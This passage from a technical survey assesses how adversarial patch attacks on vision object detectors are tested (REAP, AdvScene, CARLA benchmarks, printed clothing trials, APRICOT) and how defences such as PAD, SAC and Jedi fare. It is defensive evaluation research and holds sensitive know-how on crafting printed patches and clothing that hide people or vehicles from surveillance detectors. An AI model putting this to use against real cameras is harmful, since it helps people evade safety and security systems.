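Four points supply the eight coordinates needed to find the eight unknowns, a to h. The denominator makes parts of the sign that are further from the camera appear smaller. A triangular sign has only three corners, so REAP uses a simpler transform for it, with g and h set to zero, that doesn't reproduce this perspective effect.

REAP then adjusts each colour value P of the patch to the light on the sign:

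relit value = α · P + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the colour values on the real sign, with red, green and blue pooled together, and α is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. Suppose a sign stands in shade and these percentiles are 0.10 and 0.50. Then α is 0.40 and β is 0.10. A bright red patch pixel with values of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10 becomes

- red: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.46
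- green: 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.18
- blue: 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.14

The difference between red and green falls from 0.70 to 0.28. An overlay without relighting would keep it at 0.70, giving the attacker 2.5 times as much contrast.

The formula uses the same α and β for all three colours, so it cannot reproduce the orange light of a sunset. Applied exactly as written, it also fails on a sign that is more than 80% white, because both percentiles are then white values, which would make almost any patch nearly uniform.

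To choose the transforms, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in each of four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each photograph without one and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 with the perspective transform and 1.72 with shifting and scaling alone, apparently in pixels. The typical colour error after relighting was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not compare a detector's output on the real and rendered patches, so this check does not establish that both would fool it equally often.

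### Success on drawn signs and real ones

For comparison, Hingun and colleagues built a synthetic test like those common in earlier work. It places a drawing of a sign on a random background and rotates the sign by up to 15 degrees. They made new patches for each test and set the detection thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The table gives ASR on the 11-group version of REAP. The small patch is 10 inches square, and "large" means two 10-by-20-inch patches. AT stands for adversarial training.

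| Detector | Small, synthetic | Small, REAP | Large, synthetic | Large, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, AT | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, AT | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, AT | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The synthetic test overstated the attack's success rate (ASR) in every case, but by amounts that varied too much to correct by subtracting a constant. With small patches on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, ASR on circular signs was 98.8% in the synthetic test and 26.2% on REAP, while ASR on small diamonds was 99.9% and 89.1%. ASR was higher on large rectangular signs than on medium ones in the synthetic test (84.8% against 50.8%), but lower on REAP (10.2% against 34.0%). The synthetic scores also depended on arbitrary settings.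 Changing the range of rotation used when making the patches moved ASR by 20 to 40 points for many signs.

Besides the patch, the two tests differ in their signs, which are drawn in one and real in the other. A second experiment isolates the effect of rendering by keeping the real signs and switching off one transform at a time. Without relighting, mAP under attack fell from 53.2% to 39.3% for Faster R-CNN and from 47.4% to 30.6% for YOLOF. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and scaling lowered it only to 49.9% and 46.0%, respectively. Lighting therefore mattered more than geometry here, probably because road signs face the traffic and, unlike patches on pedestrians' coats, rarely appear at a steep angle in street photographs.

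Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than earlier work suggested. This conclusion holds better for small patches than for large ones, which still succeeded on more than 80% of signs with ordinary detectors. REAP also relies on guessed physical sizes, treating every stop sign as 36 inches wide although real ones may be 24 or 48. On a 24-inch sign, a 10-inch patch should span 42% of the width, but REAP draws it at 28%, which makes the attack too weak.

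### Adversarial training on REAP

REAP is also one of the few realistic tests to include a defence. Hingun and colleagues trained the three detectors on patches placed at random positions on signs. They optimised a separate patch for each sign in five steps, starting from the patch saved in the previous pass through the data.

On the 100-class version, small patches raised the share of signs that the ordinary Faster R-CNN missed or misclassified from 4.3% to 15.4%. With adversarial training, the share rose only from 3.1% to 3.8%. YOLOF still failed on 57.7% of signs with the largest patches, even after the training. Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on this version hardly changed, from 72.9% before the training to 73.3% after, although Hingun and colleagues say in their conclusion that the training lowers clean mAP by about five points.

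The synthetic test would have hidden much of this benefit. With small patches, YOLOF with AT had an ASR of 73.4% on that test, worse than the 56.9% for DINO without any defence. On REAP, YOLOF with AT did better, with 12.7% against 28.0% for the undefended DINO. This may be because it was trained on photographs of real signs, not on drawn signs with patches.

The very low scores for DINO with AT need more careful interpretation. When Hingun and colleagues covered whole signs with a patch, the other five detectors failed more than 99% of the time, but this one failed on only 66.2% of signs in the 11-group version. A patch this large should nearly always succeed, so the attack may have been weak. Hingun and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the detector recognised signs from their outlines, since the 11 groups differ only in shape and size. With 100 classes, where shape alone is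 not enough, ASR rose to 78%. They conclude only tentatively that the training works.

### AdvScene: moving the camera around a real place

Each REAP photograph has one fixed viewpoint, so the benchmark cannot show what happens as a car approaches a sign. AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, rebuilds a real place in three dimensions so that an evaluator can move the camera. It works as follows:

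1. The evaluator photographs the place from many positions without a patch. A method called 3D Gaussian splatting turns the photographs into a cloud of soft coloured blobs, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. Software can render this cloud from new viewpoints.
2. The evaluator picks one view, called the anchor, and optimises a flat patch for it with any existing attack.
3. AdvScene recolours the blobs on the target's surface and adds many small ones to carry the fine pattern. It fits a plane to the surface and limits how far the new blobs can move from it, so the patch doesn't float in front of the object.
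4. Other views of the clean scene act as a check. AdvScene penalises any change outside the area where the patch should appear.
5. It renders the patched scene from new angles and distances and runs the victim model on each image.

Yuan and Zhang compared the results with real photographs in seven scenes. Three contained road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the other four contained a binder, an envelope, a book and a laptop. They printed each patch, attached it and photographed it from varied positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered the same view twice, once with AdvScene and once with an overlay that warped the flat patch to suit the viewpoint. An attack succeeded if the patch made an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. The table gives ASR by distance and viewing angle, where 0°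 means the camera faces the patch.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
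| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All views | All angles | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

At less than 1 m and more than 45 degrees, the printed patch succeeded in 0.19% of views, while the overlay predicted 59.85%. Yuan and Zhang attribute the gap to the overlay preserving a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at a steep angle. The angle alone cannot explain the gap, because the printed patch succeeded in 66.89% of views at the same angles from 1 to 3 m. The objects and exact viewpoints may differ between the two distance ranges.

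Yuan and Zhang also report how closely each method agrees with the printed patch, defined as 100% minus the difference between the two success rates. Over all views, the overlay's agreement is 100 − (51.72 − 45.26) = 93.54%. But the overlay's success rate was too high in two of the eight groups of views and too low in the other six, and these errors offset each other in the overall figure. When each group in the table counts equally, the overlay is wrong by an average of 19 points.

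AdvScene's overall agreement of 99.30% is high partly because its errors cancel out in the same way. Its average error across the eight groups is about 6 points, which is still only a third of the overlay's. Its largest errors are beyond 3 m, where it predicted 42.17% and 34.79% but the printed patch achieved 24.70% and 20.24%. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction and the camera's position matter more when the target occupies few pixels. They base their main conclusions on shorter distances, but most surveillance and vehicle cameras are more than 3 m from their targets.

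Even within one group, printed and rendered patches can have equal success rates but succeed in different views. Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs of images, so they could have run a stricter test by counting how often the two outcomes agreed.

The AdvScene experiments also included two object detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, but without matching photographs of printed patches. In 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, patches on roadside signs quickly lost their effect as the view changed, and moving the camera in one direction often weakened the attack more than moving it in the other. A car sees a sign from one side of the road, so views to the left and right of the anchor view are not equivalent. The two detectors also failed over different ranges of distance and angle, so the range measured for one does not apply to the other.

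### The best place for a patch on a car

An error in simulation can also change which attack looks most dangerous. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (June 2026), Woo and Lee used a YOLOv3 detector adapted to aerial images to compare a patch on a car's roof with three long strips on the ground around the car. They recorded the physical tests from a tall building at about 40 m and from a drone at about 60 m.

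In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 85.51% on average and the roof patch by 72.59%. When printed, the roof patch was more effective. For two cars standing in sunlight, it reduced the average score to 0.251 and 0.285 times the score without a patch, compared with 0.429 and 0.748 times for the strips. The roof patch moves with the car, whereas Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on precise placement relative to the car, which a small error or a change of viewpoint disturbs.

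In their digital tests, however, the roof patch was slightly stronger than the strips by mAP. It cut the detector's score from 56.22% to 5.98%, while the strips cut it to 7.46%. The apparent reversal between digital and physical tests therefore depends partly on the choice of measurement. A random pattern on the roof cut mAP to 20.01%, so covering the car accounted for much of the drop.

The same conflict affects another of their conclusions. They judged that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation did not help the attack, because the resulting patches reduced objectness less. Yet these patches lowered mAP further, to 4.10% when placed on the roof and 4.93% when placed around the car.

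The physical evidence is limited to one detector and a few vehicles. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

### Colours that a printer can produce

Neither REAP nor AdvScene models the loss of colour in printing. The usual non-printability score compares a patch with a generic list of printable colours, but the colours that can be printed depend on the printer and paper. In the September 2026 study of roof decals, Shrestha and colleagues instead printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each result with the requested colour. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived difference, on which 1 is barely visible. Average colour strength fell by 46%.

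They then optimised two sets of decals, one using an evenly spaced set of digital colours and the other using the measured colours, with all other settings identical. They tested both sets on simulated aerial images of three vehicles left out of the optimisation, using detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel.

Over three repeated optimisations, the measured colours clearly strengthened the attack against three of the six standard segmentation models, by 12 percentage points in one case. They slightly weakened it against two of the four detectors. Testing with arbitrary digital colours can therefore miss the worst case, because a patch restricted to real ink colours can be stronger.

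Shrestha and colleagues used 11 more decals on one segmentation model to test whether the effect arises because duller colours push the optimiser towards patterns that still work when photographed. The results did not support this explanation, and neither the strength of the colours nor their number explained the effect. Three sets of colours with the same number of inks and similar lightness and strength, but different hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The choice of hues therefore mattered, but the reason is unknown.

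On detectors, the decals barely worked with either set. Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the success rate of an unoptimised decal of the same size from every result, and the largest difference for any detector was 2.6 percentage points. With the measured colours, the FCOS detector failed on 5.3% of vehicles carrying the optimised decal and 4.9% of those carrying the unoptimised one.

For the physical test, they put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. None of the 21 attacks within that range succeeded. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

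1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, the limit is 13.3%. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 12.1%, so the trial cannot show that the simulation was wrong. The limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and were not fully independent.

### Simulated worlds

Rendering the whole scene gives an evaluator more control than editing photographs. Many studies use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with towns, vehicles, pedestrians and weather. The largest comparison, *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tested 23 attacks on 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations.

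For each attack, PADetBench renders the same object from the same camera position, with the same sun and weather, and changes only the surface pattern. It also includes clean objects and objects with random noise as controls. Outdoors, the light and camera angle shift between patches, so a difference of a few points between two attacks may come from those changes. Lian and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match conditions perfectly in real trials.

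The simulated attacks use ready-made patterns from earlier papers. With 48 detectors, most pairings of pattern and detector must be transfer attacks, so a low success rate may mean only that the pattern was made for another model. An evaluator testing a defence would need to optimise new patterns.

That optimisation is awkward in CARLA because its renderer provides no gradients. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) replaces a green rectangle in 20 CARLA scenes with a patch, and approximates the rendering with an ordinary perspective transform, which is differentiable. The study then renders the finished patches inside CARLA. The evaluation it builds on, from the US defence research programme GARD, only pasted patches into the images.

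*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that CARLA's daylight bleached the colours of patches and made optimisation difficult, so the researchers removed the realistic lighting effects and varied brightness, contrast and saturation instead. This made the attack easier to study, but it left out the factor that mattered most in REAP.

Simulated images also differ from photographs even without an attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this gap made publicly available YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 models perform worse on CARLA images. Retraining the detector on simulated images may restore its accuracy, but the evaluator is then no longer testing the model in use. *ALLUDE* (2026), a newer CARLA-based system, lets the evaluator change the object type, renderer and detector separately. Earlier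 tests often used one fixed combination of the three, with an old detector.

The table compares what an evaluator can control with each approach and what remains outside the test.

| Approach | What it controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple overlay | Size, position, rotation in the image | Surface, scene lighting, printing |
| REAP | Patch design and physical size on real signs, with matching light | New viewpoints, coloured light, printing, clothing |
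| AdvScene | Camera position, angle and zoom in a copy of a real place | New lighting and weather, printing, movement, bending surfaces |
| PADetBench | Weather, sun, viewpoint, object and surface pattern | Printing, the look of real photographs, a particular real site |
| Measured ink colours with aerial simulation | Printer colours, altitude, angle, loss of detail | Weather, motion blur, full-size outdoor trials |

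No approach in the table covers everything, but an evaluator could in principle combine them by measuring the colours a printer can produce, optimising a patch using only those colours, and placing it in a reconstruction of the site where the camera will operate.

### What these errors mean for a defence

Apart from the adversarial training in REAP, these studies measure attacks on undefended models. They show that overlays give a defence unrealistic input, but not how PAD, NutNet or any other masking defence would rank on more realistic input.

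An overlay that is too bright could make a defence look either worse or better than it is, because it makes the attack stronger but also makes the patch easier to find. For example, Adversarial Spectrum Defense flags a fine checkerboard if the contrast between its squares is above 0.17. A checkerboard with a contrast of 0.40 is well above that threshold in an overlay. On the shaded sign in the REAP example, α is 0.40, so the contrast falls to 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and the mask misses it. The patch is also a weaker attack at that contrast, and only a test can show which change matters more.

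Distance creates a similar conflict because averaging removes fine detail that the attack may need, but Local Gradients Smoothing also uses sharp detail to locate patches. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that such defences may have more trouble locating their smoother decals, though they tested no defence. PAD's compression cue may also be more useful against pasted patches than printed ones.

Better rendering can also introduce artefacts that affect a defence. AdvScene's added blobs may differ slightly in texture from the rest of the scene, and a masking defence could detect this difference even if it doesn't affect a classifier. A defence that models ordinary photographs, such as NutNet, might treat much of a CARLA scene as suspicious. To check for these effects, the evaluator can render a harmless printed picture in the same place as the patch and test whether the defence masks it more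 often than it masks the real print in a photograph.

For an adaptive test, the evaluator should optimise the patch through the renderer, the defence and the detector together. Rendering an old patch more realistically is not enough, because a patch optimised as a bright, front-facing overlay may fail in the new images even without a defence. REAP's transforms have usable gradients, so the rendering step needs no approximation. With CARLA, the evaluator can use BPDA, taking the gradient from a simpler transform.

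The evaluator can then check the simulation against a small set of photographs of printed patches. They should compare the detector's results on matched real and rendered images both with and without the defence, because a simulation that is accurate for the undefended detector may still be inaccurate for the defended one. They should report the differences separately for each range of distance and angle.

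## Testing with printed patches and clothing in front of a camera

A camera trial includes the printing, lighting, movement and recording that a simulation only approximates. It is also slow and expensive, so most studies film a few people with a few patches, often ones made for an undefended detector. A small trial can show that a printed attack works, but showing that a defence works takes more evidence, because a printed patch can fail for many reasons unrelated to the defence.

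### Designing the trial

The main attack should be a printed patch optimised against the detector and the defence together, as in a digital adaptive test. Each run of the optimiser produces a different pattern, so printing several patches is safer than relying on one. The trial also needs controls, and the evaluator should run every recording through the detector both with and without the defence.

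| What the person carries or wears | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | How often the detector misses people anyway |
| A plain board or plain clothes | The effect of covering part of the body |
| A random pattern from the same printer | Whether any bold print has the same effect |
| A patch made for the undefended detector | Whether printed attacks work in this setting at all |
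| A patch made for the defended system | How well the defence protects against an informed attacker |

If the fourth row shows no effect without the defence, the printing or the set-up is probably at fault, and a low success rate in the fifth row is weak evidence that the defence works. If the detector misses people carrying the random pattern only when the defence is on, the defence is causing the misses.

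Feng and colleagues, who developed the canary and woodpecker patches, took 1,960 photographs of people holding printed patches and another 1,960 without patches. The photographs covered 14 situations, each split equally between indoor and outdoor scenes. The photographs without patches let them measure false alarms in ordinary scenes, but not false alarms caused by a harmless print of the same size.

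Distances, angles and lighting also need planning. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a 24 cm square patch with 20 runs at every combination of distance and angle. Twenty runs are enough to show where a patch nearly always or nearly never works, but not to detect small differences. If the attack succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 27% to 73%. The paper's patch was most effective at 1 to 1.5 m, much closer than most surveillance cameras are to the people they film. Reconstructing the site, for example with Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene method, could help the evaluator choose which views to test with the most runs.

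Tests should include several people, because height, build and gait change how a patch hangs and how much of it the camera captures. Using several cameras is also useful, because they sharpen and compress images differently, and some defences rely on the detail that this processing alters.

Before filming, the evaluator should fix the positions and write down the success rule, including the score threshold, the required IoU and the interval between counted frames. Feng and colleagues adjusted the positions, sizes and angles of their patches to obtain as many successful attacks as possible. A set collected this way is suitable for testing whether a defence notices successful attacks, but not for measuring how often an attack succeeds.

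### Thirty printed patches

Zheng and colleagues added a camera trial to their benchmark. They chose 30 of their patches and recorded 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles from −90° to 90° and under five light levels. They had made the patches for undefended detectors, so the trial was non-adaptive.

This is an average of 18 frames per patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations, so the trial cannot have covered all of them at several angles for every patch. An apparent effect of distance may therefore be partly due to the light, the angle or the choice of patches.

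The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 m. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. At steep angles, the camera sees less of the patch, so a high AP there is partly due to a weaker attack. Averaging over all angles therefore overstates how well every defence works against someone walking towards the camera.

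Defences that did well in the digital tests generally did well in the camera trial too. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) and NAPGuard, for example, removed printed patches so that the detector found the person again. PAD was an exception, with the second-highest mean AP in the digital tests but worse results than many other defences in the camera trial. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

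Zheng and colleagues did not test why this happened, but PAD's design suggests a reason. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that its compression cue may weaken when the same camera captures both the patch and the scene. PAD still marks the highest fifth of its suspicion values, so if the patch no longer stands out, PAD marks other regions instead, and the Segment Anything Model may extend a marked area to the whole person. Running PAD on the recorded frames with each cue alone would test this explanation.

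### Nine defences against four sets of clothes

Clothing is a harder test than cardboard because it covers most of the body and is visible from every side. In an October 2025 study, Zhang, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN with printed shirts and trousers. Eight appeared in earlier sections. The ninth, Information Distribution Based Defense (IDBD), searches for regions with both high entropy and strong pixel gradients.

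The researchers optimised each texture on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person, placed in front of 376 backgrounds. A tailor cannot put every part of a pattern exactly where the software placed it, and the same clothes sit differently on different bodies. At each step, the software therefore cropped the texture from a random position in a version 10% wider and taller. In digital tests, textures optimised without these random shifts lost more of their effect when they were slightly out of place.

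The test used four sets of clothes. One set targeted the undefended detector, one the detector with adversarial training (AT), and one the detector with Feature Norm Clipping (FNC). The fourth, the joint set, targeted all three at once. No set targeted the other seven defences, so all their results come from transfer attacks.

Two actors, between 178 and 188 cm tall, turned in a circle 4 m from the camera. The researchers took frames at even intervals and drew the true bounding boxes by hand. An attack counted as successful in a frame if no "person" box passed the 0.5 thresholds for both confidence score and IoU with the true box. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), so lower figures are better for the defence.

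| Defence | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for AT | Clothes for FNC | Joint set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| AT | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
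| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The joint set hid the actors in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences, so an attacker wearing this one outfit would not need to know which of them a camera used.

Adversarial training shows most clearly why the printed attack has to target the defended system. Against the adversarially trained detector, clothes made for the undefended detector succeeded in 5.47% of frames, while clothes made for the trained detector succeeded in 76.56%. Testing with only the first set would have made the defence look nearly complete. The second set was less effective than the first against the undefended detector, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who only has to evade the defended one.

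IDBD's worst result was 69.53%, better than the 76.56% for adversarial training. This does not show that IDBD is the stronger defence, because nobody optimised clothing against it. An attacker who did so, for IDBD or any of the other six defences that were not targets, might do considerably better than the results in the table.

Averaging the figures over a full turn hides some of the risk. Most defences did best when the actor stood side-on and less of the pattern was in view. From the front, which is the more relevant view for a camera above a doorway, the joint set had an ASR above 80% with every defence.

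Zhang, Hu and colleagues also varied the distance. With the actors facing towards or away from the camera, the joint set averaged an ASR of 99.22% against the undefended detector. LGS and UDF became more effective beyond 6 m, while Jedi and IDBD worked better at close range. Averaged over all angles, ASR fell with distance for every defence except Jedi and adversarial training, and stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance.

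They attribute the result for adversarial training to the model being weak at detecting small objects. If so, some of the failures at long range would have happened even if the actors had worn plain clothes. The trial had no actors in plain clothes, so its results don't show how many of these failures the attack caused. At 4 m, the 5.47% result is a rough substitute for that control, because it shows that the adversarially trained detector rarely missed the actors for ordinary reasons.

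### Two defences that changed nothing

SAC and NAPGuard have the same four figures as the undefended detector, most likely because they found nothing to mask and the detector received the original image. Both were trained to find compact patches with clear borders, which look quite different from a patterned shirt and trousers. A mask could alter an image without changing whether the attack succeeded, but an exact match in all four columns would then be very unlikely. An evaluator can check this by recording how often a defence changes any pixels.

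In the digital tests, SAC lowered AP by 40 points on rendered clothes with a harmless random texture, so it must have been masking much of the image. It apparently responded to rendered clothing but not to printed clothing.

Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast with ordinary patches. They retrained SAC on two attack methods, one of them AdvPatch, and measured how well it recognised attacked images. With AdvPatch and YOLOv2, SAC's F1 score was 0.952 on pasted patches but 0.000 on printed ones, where it correctly flagged none of the 280 photographs. Other defences scored higher on the printed patches than on the pasted ones, with LGS rising from 0.585 to 0.841 and ObjectSeeker from 0.720 to 0.929.

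Those two sets of images differ in more than printing, because the pasted patches were in public photographs and the printed ones were in new scenes. SAC also doesn't always fail on printed patches. Against TC-EGA patches on Faster R-CNN, its score rose from 0.311 on pasted patches to 0.560 on printed ones. The safer conclusion is that a trained locator's digital score is a poor guide to how well it will work on printed patches.

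### Jedi's lost advantage

Jedi had the best digital result against the joint texture, with an AP of 17.24%, ahead of adversarial training at 11.08%. With that texture printed on clothes, it came fifth of the nine defences, with an ASR of 87.50%. With two of the other sets of clothes, Jedi did worse than no defence. The clothes made for adversarial training hid the actors in 83.59% of frames with Jedi and 67.97% with no defence, although Jedi had the best digital AP against that texture (24.18%). For the clothes made for FNC, the figures were 96.88% and 78.12%.

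Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that Jedi's digital success depended on the unrealistic rendering. This is plausible, since Jedi looks for windows with unusually high entropy and a rendered body may differ in fine texture from the photograph behind it. But they did not test this explanation, and they used AP for the rendered images and ASR for the physical test. AP takes account of boxes at every score, while ASR counts only those above 0.5. Computing ASR on the rendered images too would show how much of the reversal comes from the change of measure.

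Two other defences, LGS and IDBD, by contrast, did much better with printed clothes than in the digital test. In the digital test, they were close to useless against the texture made for the undefended detector, with APs of 0.87% and 1.72%. When actors wore the printed clothes, the detector found them in about 72% of frames with LGS and 75% with IDBD. An evaluator who used the digital results to choose which defences to test on camera would have dropped both.

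### What 128 frames can establish

Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 128ths. For example, 64.84% is 83/128 and 5.47% is 7/128. This suggests that each percentage comes from 128 frames, probably 64 of each actor, although the paper does not include these counts.

The 95% confidence interval for 64.84% would be about 56% to 73% if the 128 frames were independent, but neighbouring frames of a turning actor show the same person, fabric and light from almost the same angle, so they tend to give the same result. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and extracting more frames from the same videos would hardly reduce it.

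A better method is to calculate one success rate for each person and treat those rates as the data. Suppose six people wear the clothes and the attack succeeds in 40%, 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 90% of their frames. The mean is 65%, the standard deviation is 17.3 points, and the standard error is 17.3 / √6 = 7.1 points. For six people, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 47% to 83%.

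With two people at 60% and 70%, the mean is again 65% and the standard error is only 5 points. But two people are too few to estimate reliably how much people vary, so the confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors, or about 64 points, each way, from 1% to beyond 100%. Two actors therefore cannot provide a useful estimate for the wider population, however many frames the researchers take. The study also had only one outfit of each kind, so it cannot show how much the result depends on a particular run of the optimiser.

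In the study, clothes made to fool the undefended detector succeeded in 7 frames against the adversarially trained detector, while clothes made to fool that detector succeeded in 98. Correlation between frames is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so this finding does not depend on a precise estimate. But the results of 64.84% for adversarial training and 69.53% for IDBD differ by only six frames, which is too few to rank the two defences.

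Two actors hidden from the detector are enough to show that a defence can fail, but a developer who claims that it protects people in general needs to test it with many more people, outfits and places, because a few successes may come from easy conditions. If every defence runs on the same recordings, the evaluator should compare them frame by frame and person by person, which removes much of the variation that affects them all equally.

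### APRICOT and the limits of fixed photographs

*APRICOT*, released by the research organisation MITRE in 2019, was the first public collection of photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. It contains 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, all designed for appearing attacks. Each patch is meant to make one of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet) report an object that isn't there, chosen from ten kinds such as apples, cats and suitcases.

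Twenty volunteers took the photographs with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each received three patches, 10 inches across and printed on matte card, and photographed them in at least five public places. The volunteers chose their own distances and angles, so the pictures are varied but cover those distances and angles unevenly. The patch usually fills about 2% of the picture. Only 1.5% of the photographs show it at an angle of more than 45 degrees, and about a quarter show a bent card.

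The MITRE researchers first pasted the patches into COCO images and described the resulting success rates as an upper threshold on what the printed versions would achieve. The overall figures appear to support this, but when the results are separated by size, the printed patches succeeded more often than the pasted ones. Patches made for Faster R-CNN and tested on that detector produced the intended false object in 50% of digital images and 17% of photographs, but the pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image and were mostly much larger than the photographed ones.

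| Share of image covered | Pasted patches | Photographed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7% of 100 images | 15% of 333 |
| 10–20% | 64% of 120 images | 100% of 9 |
| Over 20% | 83% of 80 images | 100% of 2 |
| All sizes | 50% of 300 images | 17% of 344 |

The photographed patches had a higher success rate in every size group. Their overall rate was lower only because nearly all of them were small. The two larger groups contain just 11 photographs, so the first row matters most.

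Other results in the same study do show that printing weakened the attack. When any false object counted as a success, the success rate of small patches for Faster R-CNN fell from 80% in digital images to 41% in photographs. Small patches for RetinaNet produced the intended object in 5% of digital images and 1% of photographs. Counting any false object may overstate the effect of the optimised pattern, though. Square patches often produced "kite" and round ones "doughnut", so some detections may have been responses to a bright shape. Photographs of harmless prints with the same shapes and colours would have shown how often this happened.

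APRICOT gave developers real camera images without their having to run a trial, and Liu and colleagues used it to test Segment and Complete (SAC). They trained SAC on 873 photographs of 54 patches and tested it on the other 138, which show six patches. The reported fall in attack success rate from 7.97% to 2.17% corresponds to 11 successful attacks without SAC and 3 with it, a difference of about eight photographs. Because SAC was trained on other patches from the same collection, the result doesn't show how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of attack.

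A fixed set of photographs cannot test a new defence against adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the defence would change the pattern, print it again and take new pictures, but the patterns in APRICOT have not changed since 2019. For any later defence, the collection provides only non-adaptive attacks. If the detector is also new, these are transfer attacks, which may fail even without a defence.

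APRICOT also cannot show whether a defence erases other objects in the pictures, because only the patches are labelled. A defence that erased a bystander along with the patch would lose no marks, so PAD's tendency to remove people would not affect its score. APRICOT is still useful as a quick check of whether a defence responds to real printed patches.

### Are digital attacks the harder test?

Zhang, Chang and colleagues, who developed Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), argue that digital attacks are harder to defend against than physical ones. Manufacturing, lighting and distance usually weaken a pattern, so a defence that withstands the digital version should also withstand the printed one. If this were always true, an evaluator could treat digital results as an upper limit on the physical risk and use camera trials only to confirm them.

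The argument is sound when the digital and printed attacks use the same pattern, cover the same area and face a defence that does not rely on details the camera changes. Adversarial training comes close to meeting the last condition because it does not have to find the patch. In the clothing study, the texture made for the adversarially trained detector reduced its digital AP to 5.97%, while the detector still found actors wearing the printed clothes in about 23% of frames. The measures differ, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the argument.

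A digital result can put an upper limit on the risk only from printed attacks that cover no more of the body than the digital attack did. With FNC, Faster R-CNN kept an AP of at least 53% against baseline patches, even when they targeted FNC, but clothes made to attack FNC succeeded in 99.22% of frames. The clothes were more effective because they covered a larger area, not because they were printed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' study also exposed this weakness digitally, using a texture over the whole body that reduced AP to 0.91%.

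It also fails if the defence depends on something that pasting or rendering adds to the image. The camera may weaken the patch, but it may weaken the defence's cue even more. This probably explains PAD's decline and is the suggested reason for Jedi's. The digital test was also easier for SAC, which had an F1 score of zero on printed AdvPatch patches. Wei Zhang and Xiaolin Hu worked on both the ASD paper and the clothing study, so one of the clearest counterexamples comes from the same group.

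ASD's main digital tests avoid the problem of coverage because they include adaptive attacks with textures covering all of the clothes. The second problem is still unresolved, because ASD finds patterns by their contrast, and printing can lower a pattern's contrast below ASD's detection threshold while leaving the pattern strong enough to affect the object detector.

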